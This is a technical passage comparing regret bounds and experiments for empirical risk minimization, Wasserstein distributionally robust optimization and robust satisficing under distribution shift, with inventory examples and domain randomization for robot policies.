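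The earlier bound for robust satisficing had a similar defect. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, limited target regret by

$$\epsilon J_T + (2+\epsilon)L\Delta + (2+\epsilon)L\,r_n,$$

where ε is the strength of the protection and $r_n$ is a sampling error. Every term grows with ε, or at least does not fall. The bound is therefore lowest at ε = 0, where the method reduces to ERM, and this is true however large the shift is.

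Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, made the related criticism that a worst-case guarantee does not show that DRO has lower regret than other methods. They compared methods by their excess loss on shifted test data, using a version of DRO whose ball surrounds a fitted distribution, such as a Gaussian. Li and colleagues describe their DRO bound as the first to show the trade-off in the radius for target regret, a claim that is safest for the ordinary ball around the training data.

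### The bound for DRO

For DRO with radius r, the 2026 bound is

$$\text{regret} \le \underbrace{L\min_{P\in\mathcal{B}_r(P_S)} W(P,P_T)}_{\text{uncovered shift}} + \underbrace{\Lambda_r}_{\text{robustness penalty}} + (J_S-J_T) + \text{sampling error}.$$

The uncovered shift is L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. This distance is zero if the ball contains the target and Δ − r otherwise. When the target is outside the ball, a mixture of the source and the target that gives the target a share of r/Δ lies at distance r from the source and Δ − r from the target. By the triangle inequality, no distribution in the ball can be closer to the target.

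The robustness penalty $\Lambda_r$ is defined for the model that is best for the source. It is that model's highest expected loss over the ball minus its expected loss on the source, $J_S$. The penalty enters the bound because, apart from sampling error, the DRO model has the lowest worst-case loss of all allowed models, so its worst-case loss is at most the source-best model's, $J_S + \Lambda_r$. The DRO model's target loss can exceed this only by the uncovered shift.

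At r = 0 the penalty vanishes and the uncovered shift is LΔ, as for ERM. Apart from sampling error, a positive radius lowers the bound only if

$$\Lambda_r < L\,\min(r,\Delta),$$

that is, if the penalty is smaller than L times the distance covered. The penalty is never more than Lr, so a ball that stops short of the target cannot make this part of the bound worse than ERM's. A ball that extends past the target can.

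The formula also implies that the bound is lowest when the assumed radius r equals the true shift size Δ, though other radii sometimes give the same bound. This result is derived here, not taken from the paper. The penalty rises by at most L per unit of radius, and this rate never increases as the ball grows. As r increases to Δ, the uncovered shift falls at least as fast as the penalty rises, so the bound cannot increase. Beyond Δ, no uncovered shift remains, so the bound can only stay the same or rise with the penalty.

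The harm from an error depends on the slope of the penalty. Let L = 1 and Δ = 1, and suppose the penalty rises at a constant rate.

| Penalty per unit of radius | r = 0 (ERM) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each entry is the sum of the uncovered shift and the penalty. With a slope of 0.2, assuming half a unit too little shift adds 0.4 to the bound, and assuming half a unit too much adds 0.1. With a slope of 0.8, assuming too little adds 0.1 and assuming too much adds 0.4. Assuming too little shift raises this bound more than assuming too much by the same amount when the slope is below L/2. This happens when the source-best model is much less sensitive to shift than the most sensitive model allowed.

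A learner who doesn't know Δ cannot set r = Δ, so Li and colleagues calibrate the methods from partial knowledge of the shift and test them in inventory simulations. Blanchet and colleagues say that choosing the radius under an unknown shift is "not purely a statistical problem" and also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

The sampling error is larger for DRO than for ERM. In the full proof it is

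$$\frac{48\,\mathcal{C}+72\,L\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n} + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where diam is the largest distance between two possible data points. Suppose 𝒞, L, diam and M are all 1 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples the sampling error is then about 0.27 for ERM and 1.23 for DRO. No loss in this setting can exceed 1, so the DRO bound contains no information at that sample size. Bringing its sampling error down to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million examples. The constants come from the method of proof and probably overstate the real error by a wide margin. The bound is more useful for seeing how regret might depend on the radius than for predicting its value.

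### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou introduced robust satisficing in a paper published in 2023. To satisfice is to accept a result that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. The learner starts by fixing an acceptable expected loss τ, slightly above the lowest loss reachable on the training data:

$$\tau = \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta,Z)] + \epsilon.$$

The tolerance ε is the training performance that the learner is willing to give up. (In the 2024 paper ε is a percentage of the lowest training loss, and in the 2026 paper it is an amount added to it.) The method then looks for the model whose loss exceeds τ as slowly as possible when the distribution moves away from the training data:

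$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge 0}\ k \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)] \le \tau + k\,W(P,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every distribution } P.$$

The smallest possible k is the fragility. If τ is 0.25 and the fragility is 0.6, the expected loss is at most 0.55 for any distribution at distance 0.5, and at most 0.85 at distance 1. DRO is based on the worst loss inside a ball and gives no direct guarantee for distributions outside it. Robust satisficing needs no radius because it bounds the expected loss at every distance with a straight line that starts at τ, and makes the slope of that line as small as possible.

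Setting ε to zero leaves only the ERM models, since no other model reaches the required training loss. A larger ε admits more models and can lower the fragility. The fragility is never more than L, because an ERM model always satisfies the constraint with k = L. The 2026 bound for robust satisficing is

$$\text{regret} \le \underbrace{k\Delta}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\epsilon}_{\text{tolerance}} + (J_S-J_T) + \text{sampling error}.$$

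DRO reduces the distance that L multiplies, whereas robust satisficing replaces L with the smaller number k. Apart from sampling error, the robust satisficing bound is lower than ERM's if ε < (L − k)Δ, so giving up training performance improves the bound only when the shift is large enough. The sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The 2024 bound shrank like $n^{-1/d}$ in d > 2 dimensions because its proof required the training sample to be close to the source distribution in Wasserstein distance. The new proof requires only the expected losses to be close, although the diameter in the sampling error may grow with the dimension.

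A learner who chooses a tolerance instead of a radius still makes an assumption about shift size, because the tolerance implies a radius whose value the learner doesn't see. In linear regression with a Lipschitz loss, Li, Xu and Zhan show that each tolerance has a matching radius at which DRO gives the same coefficients. They cite a 2025 result by Wang, Ran, Zhou and He that extends this match to a broad class of convex problems.

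The tolerance may still be easier to set than the radius. Li, Xu and Zhan trained regression models on data with true coefficients of 2 and −1 and tested them on a target with coefficients of 1.8 and −0.9. DRO had a lower squared error than ERM for radii below 0.24 and did best at about 0.215. Robust satisficing did better than ERM for tolerances below 40% and did best at about 28.5%, where its error was similar to DRO's lowest. For settings within 15% of the best one, the error rose as high as 0.30 with DRO but only to about 0.125 with robust satisficing. Both methods produce the same sequence of models as their settings vary, so this difference comes only from the scales of the radius and the tolerance.

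The target in this experiment also suits both methods. In this problem both methods shrink the coefficients towards zero, and the target coefficients are the source coefficients shrunk by a tenth. Li, Xu and Zhan chose such targets deliberately. If the coefficients had grown by a tenth instead, shrinking would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

Some evidence from another setting, sequential decision-making, suggests that robust satisficing works better than DRO when the shift is misjudged. In the experiments in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023), a DRO method could achieve higher rewards when its ambiguity set closely matched the true range of shift, but the satisficing method did better when the estimate was too low or too high.

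### An example with one number to choose

Li and colleagues illustrate the three bounds with a problem in which the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|, which is zero when xz = 1. All the source data have z = 1, so there is no sampling error. All the target data have some other value, z = a, so the shift size is |a − 1|. The loss changes by at most x per unit of z, and x is at most 1, so L = 1.

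ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero loss on the source. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 accepts any x with a source loss of at most 0.6, which means x ≥ 0.4. The loss changes more slowly with z when x is smaller, so the method chooses x = 0.4, which has a fragility of 0.4.

For DRO, the worst loss over a ball of radius r is (1 − x) + rx, or 1 − (1 − r)x. If r is below 1, this loss falls as x rises, so the DRO solution is x = 1, the same as for ERM. If r is above 1, the DRO solution is x = 0, which has a loss of 1 for every target. All values of x, including 0.4, tie only when r = 1.

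The bounds in the table are for the target loss, which is the regret plus the lowest possible loss.

| Target | Lowest possible loss | Loss of ERM (x = 1) | Loss of robust satisficing (x = 0.4) | Bound, ERM | Bound, DRO with r = 0.5 | Bound, robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| z = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| z = 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
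| z = −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Robust satisficing does 0.6 worse than ERM when there is no shift, and 0.8, 2.4 and 0.6 better on the three shifted targets. It does worse than ERM whenever the target lies between 0 and about 1.43. The example favours robust satisficing somewhat because x cannot exceed 1. The best x for any target is therefore never larger than ERM's, so the only useful change is to lower x, as robust satisficing does. If x could go up to 2, the best x for a target at z = 0.5 would be 2. If both methods kept their current choices of x, the loss at that target would be 0.5 for ERM and 0.8 for robust satisficing.

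The DRO bound is never lower than the ERM bound here because the source-best model, x = 1, is also the most sensitive model allowed, which makes the penalty the full Lr. The uncovered shift and the penalty then add up to the larger of Δ and r, so the bound is constant for radii up to Δ and rises for larger ones. This comparison of bounds matches DRO's behavior for radii below 1, where DRO and ERM make the same decision, but not for larger radii. With r = 1.5 and a target at z = 4, DRO has a loss of 1 and ERM has a loss of 3, yet both bounds are 3.

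### When bounds and losses disagree

A method with a smaller upper bound on its loss can still have the larger loss, because the bounds may overstate the losses of two methods by different amounts. At z = 2, the bounds for ERM and robust satisficing are both 1, but the loss of robust satisficing is a fifth of ERM's. For targets between about 1.43 and 2, ERM has the lower bound but the higher loss.

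Li and colleagues prove that the ERM bound is exact in this example for every target, so the shift term LΔ cannot be improved in general. They give no matching result for DRO or robust satisficing. The robust satisficing bound is exact here for targets at or below z = 1 but loose above that, because it treats shifts in either direction as equally harmful.

A small change to the example, which is not in the paper, produces the opposite disagreement. If the source data are at z = 2 and the target is at z = 4, ERM chooses x = 0.5, and so does DRO with any radius below 2. Both have a target loss of 1. The shift size is 2, so the ERM bound is 2. The loss of the source-best model changes by only 0.5 per unit of z, so with r = 1.5 the penalty is 0.75. Adding the uncovered shift of 0.5 gives a DRO bound of 1.25, more than a third lower than the ERM bound, even though both methods choose the same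 x. The bounds differ because the ERM bound uses the sensitivity of the most sensitive model allowed, while the DRO penalty uses the sensitivity of the source-best model. Using that smaller sensitivity for ERM as well would give a bound of 1, which is lower than DRO's and equal to the actual target loss.

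## Ordering stock when the shift in demand is misjudged

Li and colleagues tested DRO and robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, on two inventory problems. The simpler one is the newsvendor problem. A seller must order stock before knowing the demand, and pays for every unit left over and every unit short. If x is the order, z the demand, h the cost of a surplus unit and b the cost of a missing one, the loss is

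$$f(x,z) = h\,(x-z)_+ + b\,(z-x)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. An extra unit is worth ordering as long as b times the chance of needing it exceeds h times the chance of not needing it. The best order is therefore the quantile of demand at level b/(b + h). With h = 1 and b = 4, the seller should order enough to meet demand on 80% of days. Pinson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers*, derives a rule of the same form for a wind farm that must offer electricity a day in advance and may pay a penalty if its output differs from the offer.

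### Why a larger radius may not change the order

One would expect a seller who prepares for a larger shift to order more. With an ordinary Wasserstein ball this doesn't happen. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that if the loss is convex in z and z can take any value, the worst expected loss over a ball of radius r is

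$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x,z_i) + r\,\kappa(x),$$

where κ(x) is the steepest slope of the loss as demand changes. The newsvendor loss rises by h for each unit that demand falls below the order, and by b for each unit that demand exceeds it. If b is larger than h, the steepest slope is b for every order. The worst case for every order then rises by the same amount, rb, and the best order is the one ERM chooses. With b = 4, a radius of 10 adds 40 to the worst-case loss of an order of 5 units and also to that of an order of 500.

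This happens because a Wasserstein ball allows small amounts of probability to move very far. A radius of 10 allows a thousandth of the probability to move up by 10,000 units. Such extreme demand exceeds any sensible order, so each unit of movement adds a loss of almost exactly b, and a slightly larger order does not reduce it.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why ERM performs surprisingly well on new data in such problems, but it is no reason to expect ERM to do well under a real shift. If demand rises by 16 units, the ERM and DRO orders are both about 16 units too low. The DRO bound of Li and colleagues is consistent with this, because the robustness penalty here is the full Lr and no radius can bring the bound below ERM's.

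In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) compares three ways of setting the radius of a Wasserstein ball around a fitted model of demand, using 25,000 simulated ordering tasks with costs of 1 and 4. The average radii were 9.96, 9.98 and 26.56. The largest balls contained the true distribution in about 99% of tasks and the others in about 96%, but the mean regret was 1.2223 for all three methods. Centring the ball on the raw data instead of the fitted model gave a lower mean regret of 0.6783.

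The radius can affect the best offer if the ambiguity set has a different shape. Pinson uses a result by Fu and colleagues for a set that contains every distribution between a lower and an upper limit. The wind farm's output is a fraction of its capacity, so it is bounded. As the radius grows, the best offer moves away from the ordinary quantile towards a fixed fraction of capacity.

Pinson also simulated a case in which the forecast of output is correct but the producer has to estimate the penalties from ten past observations. The expected loss was lowest for a middle range of radii. With a radius near zero, the producer relied on a poor estimate of the penalties, and with a large radius, it offered its average output.

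In their newsvendor simulation, Li and colleagues restrict the set of distributions to Gaussians with the same covariance as the source and a mean within r of the source mean. Any shift then moves the whole demand distribution, so ordering more does help after demand rises.

The effect is easy to calculate for one product. Let y be the amount by which the order exceeds the source mean, and suppose r is large compared with the random variation in demand. The loss is about b(r − y) if the mean rises by r, and h(r + y) if it falls by r. The worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

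$$y = \frac{b-h}{b+h}\,r.$$

With costs of 1 and 4, the seller orders 0.6 units more for every extra unit of assumed shift.

### Turning partial knowledge into a radius or an acceptable loss

A seller may know how much demand will shift but not for which products, or the reverse. Li and colleagues propose a way to use each kind of knowledge to choose the settings of the two methods.

| What the learner knows | Radius for DRO | Acceptable loss for robust satisficing |
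|---|---|---|
| The shift size Δ, but not the direction | Δ | The worst loss of the ERM solution over a ball of radius Δ |
| The direction, with a guessed size t | The distance from the source to the target implied by t | The loss of the ERM solution on that implied target |

They then compare the parts of the two regret bounds that depend on the method. For DRO, these are the uncovered shift and the robustness penalty. For robust satisficing, they are the tolerance and k times Δ, where k is the fragility.

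Proposition 3 covers the case where the size of the shift is known. DRO's ball then reaches the target, so its bound has no term for uncovered shift, while the robust satisficing bound still has a shift term of kΔ. The bounds' remaining terms are equal apart from sampling error. One is the increase in the source-best solution's loss from the source to the worst case, and the other is the same increase for the ERM solution, which approaches the source-best one as data accumulate. DRO's bound is therefore lower by kΔ, up to sampling error. The proof assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate as the decision changes, and that the source loss rises at least quadratically away from the best decision. The sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

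Applying these settings to the earlier example, with loss |1 − xz| and a source at z = 1, shows the limits of the ranking. If the known shift size is 0.5, DRO keeps x = 1. ERM's worst loss over the ball is 0.5, so robust satisficing accepts a source loss of 0.5 and chooses x = 0.5. The bounds on the target loss are 0.5 for DRO and 0.75 for robust satisficing. The losses equal these bounds if the target is at z = 0.5. But if it is at z = 1.5, DRO's loss is still 0.5 and that of robust satisficing is only 0.25. Averaged over the two directions, both methods have a loss of 0.5.

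Propositions 4 and 5 cover a known direction. The possible targets form a path $P_t$ that starts at the source, and the distance from the source must never decrease along it. Proposition 4 compares the penalties. Apart from sampling error, DRO's penalty exceeds the tolerance of robust satisficing by at least

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{B}} V(P) - V(P_t),$$

where V(P) is the expected loss under P of the best decision for the source, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the ball around the source that just reaches the assumed target. This is the difference between the worst loss anywhere in the ball and the loss at the target the learner actually expects. DRO pays for protection in every direction although the learner knows that only one is possible.

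Proposition 5 compares the shift terms:

- **The assumed size is far too small.** If the assumed size divided by the true size is at most 1 − k/L, robust satisficing has the smaller shift term. With k = 0.4 and L = 1, the assumed size must be at most 60% of the true one. Together with Proposition 4, this gives robust satisficing the lower bound overall.
- **The assumed size is correct or too large.** DRO's shift term is zero and that of robust satisficing is still kΔ. DRO also has the larger penalty, so the overall comparison can go either way.

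If the known direction is also the worst one for the source-best decision, the extra penalty disappears. DRO's bound is then the lower of the two when the assumed size is correct, too large, or slightly too small.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DRO because knowing the direction of the shift changes only the radius of the ball, which still extends equally far in all directions. A set restricted to the known path would avoid most of the extra penalty in Proposition 4, but Li and colleagues do not test one.

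### Two products that share a warehouse

In the newsvendor simulation, a seller orders two products and has room for 105 units in total. Demand for each has a source mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. A surplus unit of either product costs 1. A missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The true shift in the known-direction experiments is 16, or eight standard deviations.

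Given the exact source distribution, ERM would order 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2, which leaves room for only 1.7 more units, far too little for an increase of 16. Once a robust method has filled that space, it can only replace one product with the other, and DRO favours product 2 because shortages of it cost more. A seller who assumes a larger shift therefore gives more of the warehouse to product 2.

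The table shows the size of this bet. Its figures are calculated from the simulation's equations, not taken from the paper, and assume that the seller knows the source mean exactly. The whole shift of 16 falls on one product.

| Assumed shift | DRO order (product 1, product 2) | Loss if demand for product 2 rises | Loss if demand for product 1 rises | Loss with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 51.3, 51.9 | 72.9 | 47.0 | 5.5 |
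| 16 | 47.9, 57.1 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 40.8, 64.2 | 37.8 | 89.9 | 41.9 |
| 48 | 33.7, 71.3 | 54.4 | 118.4 | 70.4 |
| 64 | 26.5, 78.5 | 82.9 | 146.9 | 98.9 |

The lowest possible loss is 37.4 in either shifted case. If demand for product 2 rises, DRO comes close to this with a radius of 32, twice the true shift. With the correct radius of 16, it orders too little of product 2 because it also guards against a rise in demand for product 1. If demand for product 1 rises instead, DRO does worse than ERM at every radius in the table, including the correct one.

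Li and colleagues first gave DRO and robust satisficing the correct shift size and drew 500 random directions for the shift. DRO generally had the lower loss of the two, as Proposition 3 would suggest. Robust satisficing was worse than ERM overall, and the difference grew with the size of the shift. DRO beat ERM in some directions and lost to it in others, but its gains were larger than its losses. The table shows the same asymmetry at a radius of 16, where DRO saves 21.5 if product 2 sells more and loses 14.5 if product 1 does.

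They then fixed the direction and varied the assumed shift from a third of the true value to four times it. They drew 50 directions in which the increase fell mainly on product 2, which the robust methods protect, and 50 in which it fell mainly on product 1.

When product 2 sold more, both robust methods could beat ERM even if the assumed shift was well below the true one, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. When the assumed shift was above the true one, DRO did better than robust satisficing, but its loss rose again as the assumption became extreme. In the table, DRO's loss is higher than ERM's when the assumed shift is four times the true one.

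When product 1 sold more, DRO with a small assumed shift performed about as well as ERM, and sometimes slightly better, probably because it used the spare room in the warehouse. As the assumed shift grew, DRO became steadily worse than ERM, and robust satisficing deteriorated even faster. In these cases, assuming too little shift did less harm than assuming too much for both methods.

The results for robust satisficing are hard to interpret because the ball is unrestricted. If the mean of demand can be any distance away, both products eventually run short whatever the order, and from then on the loss rises by as much as $\sqrt{3^2+5^2}\approx 5.83$ per unit of shift. The fragility is therefore 5.83 for every order that meets the acceptable loss, including ERM's, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them. The reported orders probably depend on a limit on the means in the computation,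 or on how the solver breaks ties. Since 5.83 is also the Lipschitz constant L, the ratio k/L is 1, and the condition under which Proposition 5 favours robust satisficing cannot hold for any positive assumed shift. The proposition therefore does not explain why robust satisficing does well with small assumed shifts, although those results agree with its conclusion.

### Ten stores with a second chance to order

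The other problem, network lot-sizing, lets the seller correct mistakes at a price. Ten stores order stock in advance. Once they know the demand, they can ship goods to one another or place emergency orders. The total cost of an advance order x under demand z is

$$f(x,z) = c^{\top}x + \min_{y,w}\Big\{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,y_{ij} + l^{\top}w\Big\},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the amount shipped from store i to store j, w is the emergency order, and shipments and emergency orders must together cover any shortfall. An emergency unit costs 30. Li and colleagues set the cost of an advance unit at 5, 10 or 20. Shipping costs twice the distance between two stores, which they placed at random on a 10 × 10 grid. Each store holds at most 40 units.

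Demand at each store has a source mean of 20 and a variance of 50. The target means are the source means plus a vector of length 4, whose direction is drawn at random with no negative components. This shift is modest, since spreading it evenly would add 1.3 units per store and 12.6 in total, while the standard deviation of total demand is about 22. The learner knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size.

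When the estimated shift in demand was too small, both robust methods still generally cost less than ERM, which makes no allowance for growth in demand and so orders too little for the target. When the estimate was much too small, robust satisficing cost less than DRO.

When the assumed shift was too large and the advance cost was 5 per unit, DRO cost substantially more than both robust satisficing and ERM. Its disadvantage shrank as the advance cost rose, and at high advance costs it could do better than robust satisficing. Robust satisficing ordered steadily more as the assumed shift grew, and eventually it too could cost more than ERM.

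Overestimating the shift hurts DRO most when surplus stock is cheap. Li and colleagues explain this by splitting the total cost into the cost of advance orders and the later cost of shipping and emergency orders. Both robust methods spend more in advance than ERM to spend less later. At an advance cost of 5, a unit bought early can save six times its price, so a worst-case learner buys a great deal as soon as it assumes a moderate shift. The later costs then fall almost to zero, so any further stock saves almost nothing and its price is wasted. At an advance cost of 20, an early unit saves at most 10 net even if the store needs it, so DRO buys less for the same assumed shift.

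For a rough calculation, suppose the stores cannot ship to one another and the true shift is spread evenly. At an advance cost of 5, each store should cover its demand with probability 25/30, so ERM orders about 26.8 units per store. Filling all ten stores to their capacity of 40 would cost about 660 more and save only about 260 in emergency orders. At an advance cost of 20, ERM orders about 17 units per store. Filling the stores would then lose far more money, but a worst-case learner is also much slower to fill them.

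Emergency orders account for almost all the variation in later costs. Li and colleagues separated the cost of emergency orders from the cost of shipping in runs with advance costs of 15 and 25, and found that shipping contributed little. When demand rises everywhere, moving stock between stores cannot make up for a shortage across the whole network.

The two methods differ largely because they use different rules to turn the assumed shift into a setting, so the experiment compares these rules more than it compares two kinds of robustness. Since both methods can produce the same solutions, Li and colleagues calculated which acceptable loss would reproduce DRO's order at each radius. At an advance cost of 5, this loss rose sharply with the radius and then levelled off. It was well above the acceptable loss set by their own rule for most assumed shifts, which made robust satisficing the less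 conservative method. At a cost of 20, robust satisficing was mostly the more conservative method. At 10, the two curves crossed, so which method was more conservative depended on the assumed shift.

This study does not restrict the set to shifted Gaussians, which changes how the radius affects orders. If demand had no upper limit, each extra unit of extreme demand would require an emergency unit at 30, whatever the stores had in stock. An exact worst-case calculation would then add the same amount to the cost of every advance order, so DRO would order the same as ERM at any radius. Li and colleagues solve an approximation in which shipments and emergency orders follow linear rules. Some of DRO's heavy ordering may therefore come from this approximation, or from limits on demand in the computation, and other solvers might not reproduce it.

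The ranking also depends on how success is measured. Robust satisficing had a lower 95% quantile of total cost, which reflects the most expensive outcomes, than DRO for most assumed shifts at all three advance costs. The regret bounds concern expected loss, so they can't be used to predict these quantiles. The main patterns for both measures stayed broadly the same when the experiment was repeated with a true shift of 3 instead of 4.

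## Robot policies trained on too narrow or too wide a range of simulators

Engineers usually train robots in a physics simulator when learning by trial and error would take more practice than a real robot can safely do. The simulator is the source domain and the real robot is the target domain. The two never match exactly, because the simulator's values for friction, mass, motor strength and delay are partly wrong and some physical effects are missing.

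Domain randomization is the most common response. The engineer chooses a range for each simulator parameter, and the training program draws new values from these ranges at the start of every practice run. This trains a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, which usually runs on the real machine without further training. The wider the ranges, the larger the shift the engineer is assuming between the simulator and the real machine.

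He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay in the same way. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now transfer routinely to real robots, while policies for handling objects typically still need some real data. He and Xu note that engineers still set the ranges largely by trial and error.

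### Average and worst-case training

Let ξ stand for the simulator's parameters, ν for the distribution they come from, Ξ for the set of possible values, and J(π, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π in simulator ξ. Domain randomization maximizes an average, whereas the counterpart of DRO maximizes the worst case:

$$\pi_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi).$$

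A small example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how the two differ. A car takes a corner at speed v. If v is no higher than the track's grip g, the car earns v. Otherwise it slides off and earns nothing. The nominal grip is 1, and training draws g evenly from 1 − w to 1 + w. For speeds in this range, the average reward is

$$v\cdot\frac{1+w-v}{2w}.$$

The best speed is 1 − w when w is at most 1/3, and (1 + w)/2 for wider ranges. The worst-case speed is always 1 − w.

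| Half-width of the range, w | Speed, average training | Simulators in which that car slides off | Speed, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | none | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 44% | 0.20 |

With w = 0.3, the car drives 30% slower than it could on a track with nominal grip, because the same speed has to work on the slipperiest track in the range. If the real grip is 0.8, a car trained with w = 0.1 slides off and earns nothing, while one trained with w = 0.3 earns 0.7 of a possible 0.8.

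When w exceeds 1/3, worst-case training slows the car further, but average training speeds it up again, because the reward on most tracks outweighs the crashes on the slippery ones. A wider range therefore doesn't always make a policy more cautious, and domain randomization doesn't guarantee good results even within the training range. A penalty for crashing raises the 1/3 threshold. If the penalty were 1, both cars would drive at 1 − w until w reached 2/3.

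Some methods lie between these two. He and Xu describe EPOpt, which maximizes the average reward over the fraction of simulators where the policy does worst. Londschien used the same kind of average (CVaR) for taxi fares. Another method trains an adversary that pushes the robot off balance. He and Xu think this extra caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

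The car has to compromise because its policy cannot measure how much grip it has. A policy that could estimate the grip from the first few metres could adjust its speed, and training on a wide range of simulators would reduce its performance much less. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that takes a fraction of a second to infer such properties from its recent movements.

### Three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot

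*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three widths of simulator parameter ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. The study changed the ranges of many parameters together, including the three shown here. The error is the root mean squared difference between the commanded and actual forward speed.

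| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.3452 m/s | 0.2013 m/s | 0.2651 m/s |

The error was 71% higher with the narrow ranges than with the reference ranges, and 32% higher with the wide ones. Sideways speed and turning rate stayed consistent across all three sets, so the width of the ranges affected only one of the three measures.

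These figures almost certainly come from simulation. Cha and colleagues do not name the setting, but they also report 0.2013 for the reference ranges in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one they trained in, at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. That test used nominal parameters, so the narrow ranges probably did badly because the two simulators compute motion and contact differently, not because the robot's mass or delay fell outside the range. If so, wider ranges for mass and delay also gave some protection against differences that these parameters do not describe.

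The comparison is weak evidence that the reference width is the best one. Cha and colleagues had already adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against accuracy, so one would expect them to perform best. Results also varied between tests. In another simulated test with nominal parameters and the same command, the policies trained with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s. That implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, which is larger than the error of the narrow-range policies in the comparison.

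Training on wide ranges made the TOCABI policies' forward speed less accurate, even though the policies include a network that summarizes earlier sensor readings.

### Four levels of randomization for a race car

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained policies for a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-metre track. They first fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of real driving, then multiplied parameters during training by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. At the largest standard deviation, about 95% of the factors lie between 0.8 and 1.2, which is roughly the range that counted as narrow for the humanoid's masses. Whether a range is wide therefore depends on the machine, the task and how well the simulator already fits.

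They tested each policy over 20 laps, recording lap times, crashes and an off-track error that combines how far the car left the track and for how long. When they randomized only the friction between tyres and track, lap times tended to rise and the off-track error fell as σ, the amount of randomization, increased.

As σ grew, randomizing every parameter of the car model, including its mass and weight distribution, had a similar effect. But overall these policies had longer lap times and larger off-track errors than those trained with random friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slow driving to the policy's lack of memory, which forces it to use one cautious strategy for every version of the car.

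They chose friction randomization with σ = 0.02 as an acceptable compromise. On the real car, that policy compared with two other drivers as follows:

| Driver | Average lap | Fastest lap within the track | Off-track error per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with σ = 0.02 | 5.768 s | 5.561 s | 0.00216 m·s |
| Controller that plans ahead with the same car model | 5.804 s | 5.639 s | 0.00083 m·s |
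| Expert human driver | 5.939 s | 5.847 s | 0.01970 m·s |

Czechmanowski and colleagues do not state whether they ran the laps at the other levels on the real car or in simulation. If the laps were simulated, the smaller off-track error would show that the policies drove more cautiously, but not that they handled real conditions better.

### Errors that no range covers

Widening the range of simulators helps only if some simulator in it resembles the real machine. Czechmanowski and colleagues also trained a policy in a simulator that left out the delay in the steering and motor. On the real car, it averaged 6.785 seconds a lap, about a second slower than the policy trained with the delay. They conclude that randomization alone cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

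Cha and colleagues explain this limit with the equation of motion. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping the nominal simulator and adding an extra torque, or turning force, at the joints:

$$F(s,\ddot q) = u + d_{\xi}(s).$$

The robot's full state is s, and $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of its joints. F is the torque that this acceleration requires in the nominal simulator, given the robot's inertia, its velocity, gravity and contact with the ground. On the right, u is the commanded torque and $d_{\xi}$ is the extra torque due to the changed parameters. Wider ranges allow larger extra torques, but only of the kinds the simulator's formulas can produce. Anchor regression has a similar limit, since a larger γ protects against larger shifts only in directions in which the source already varies.

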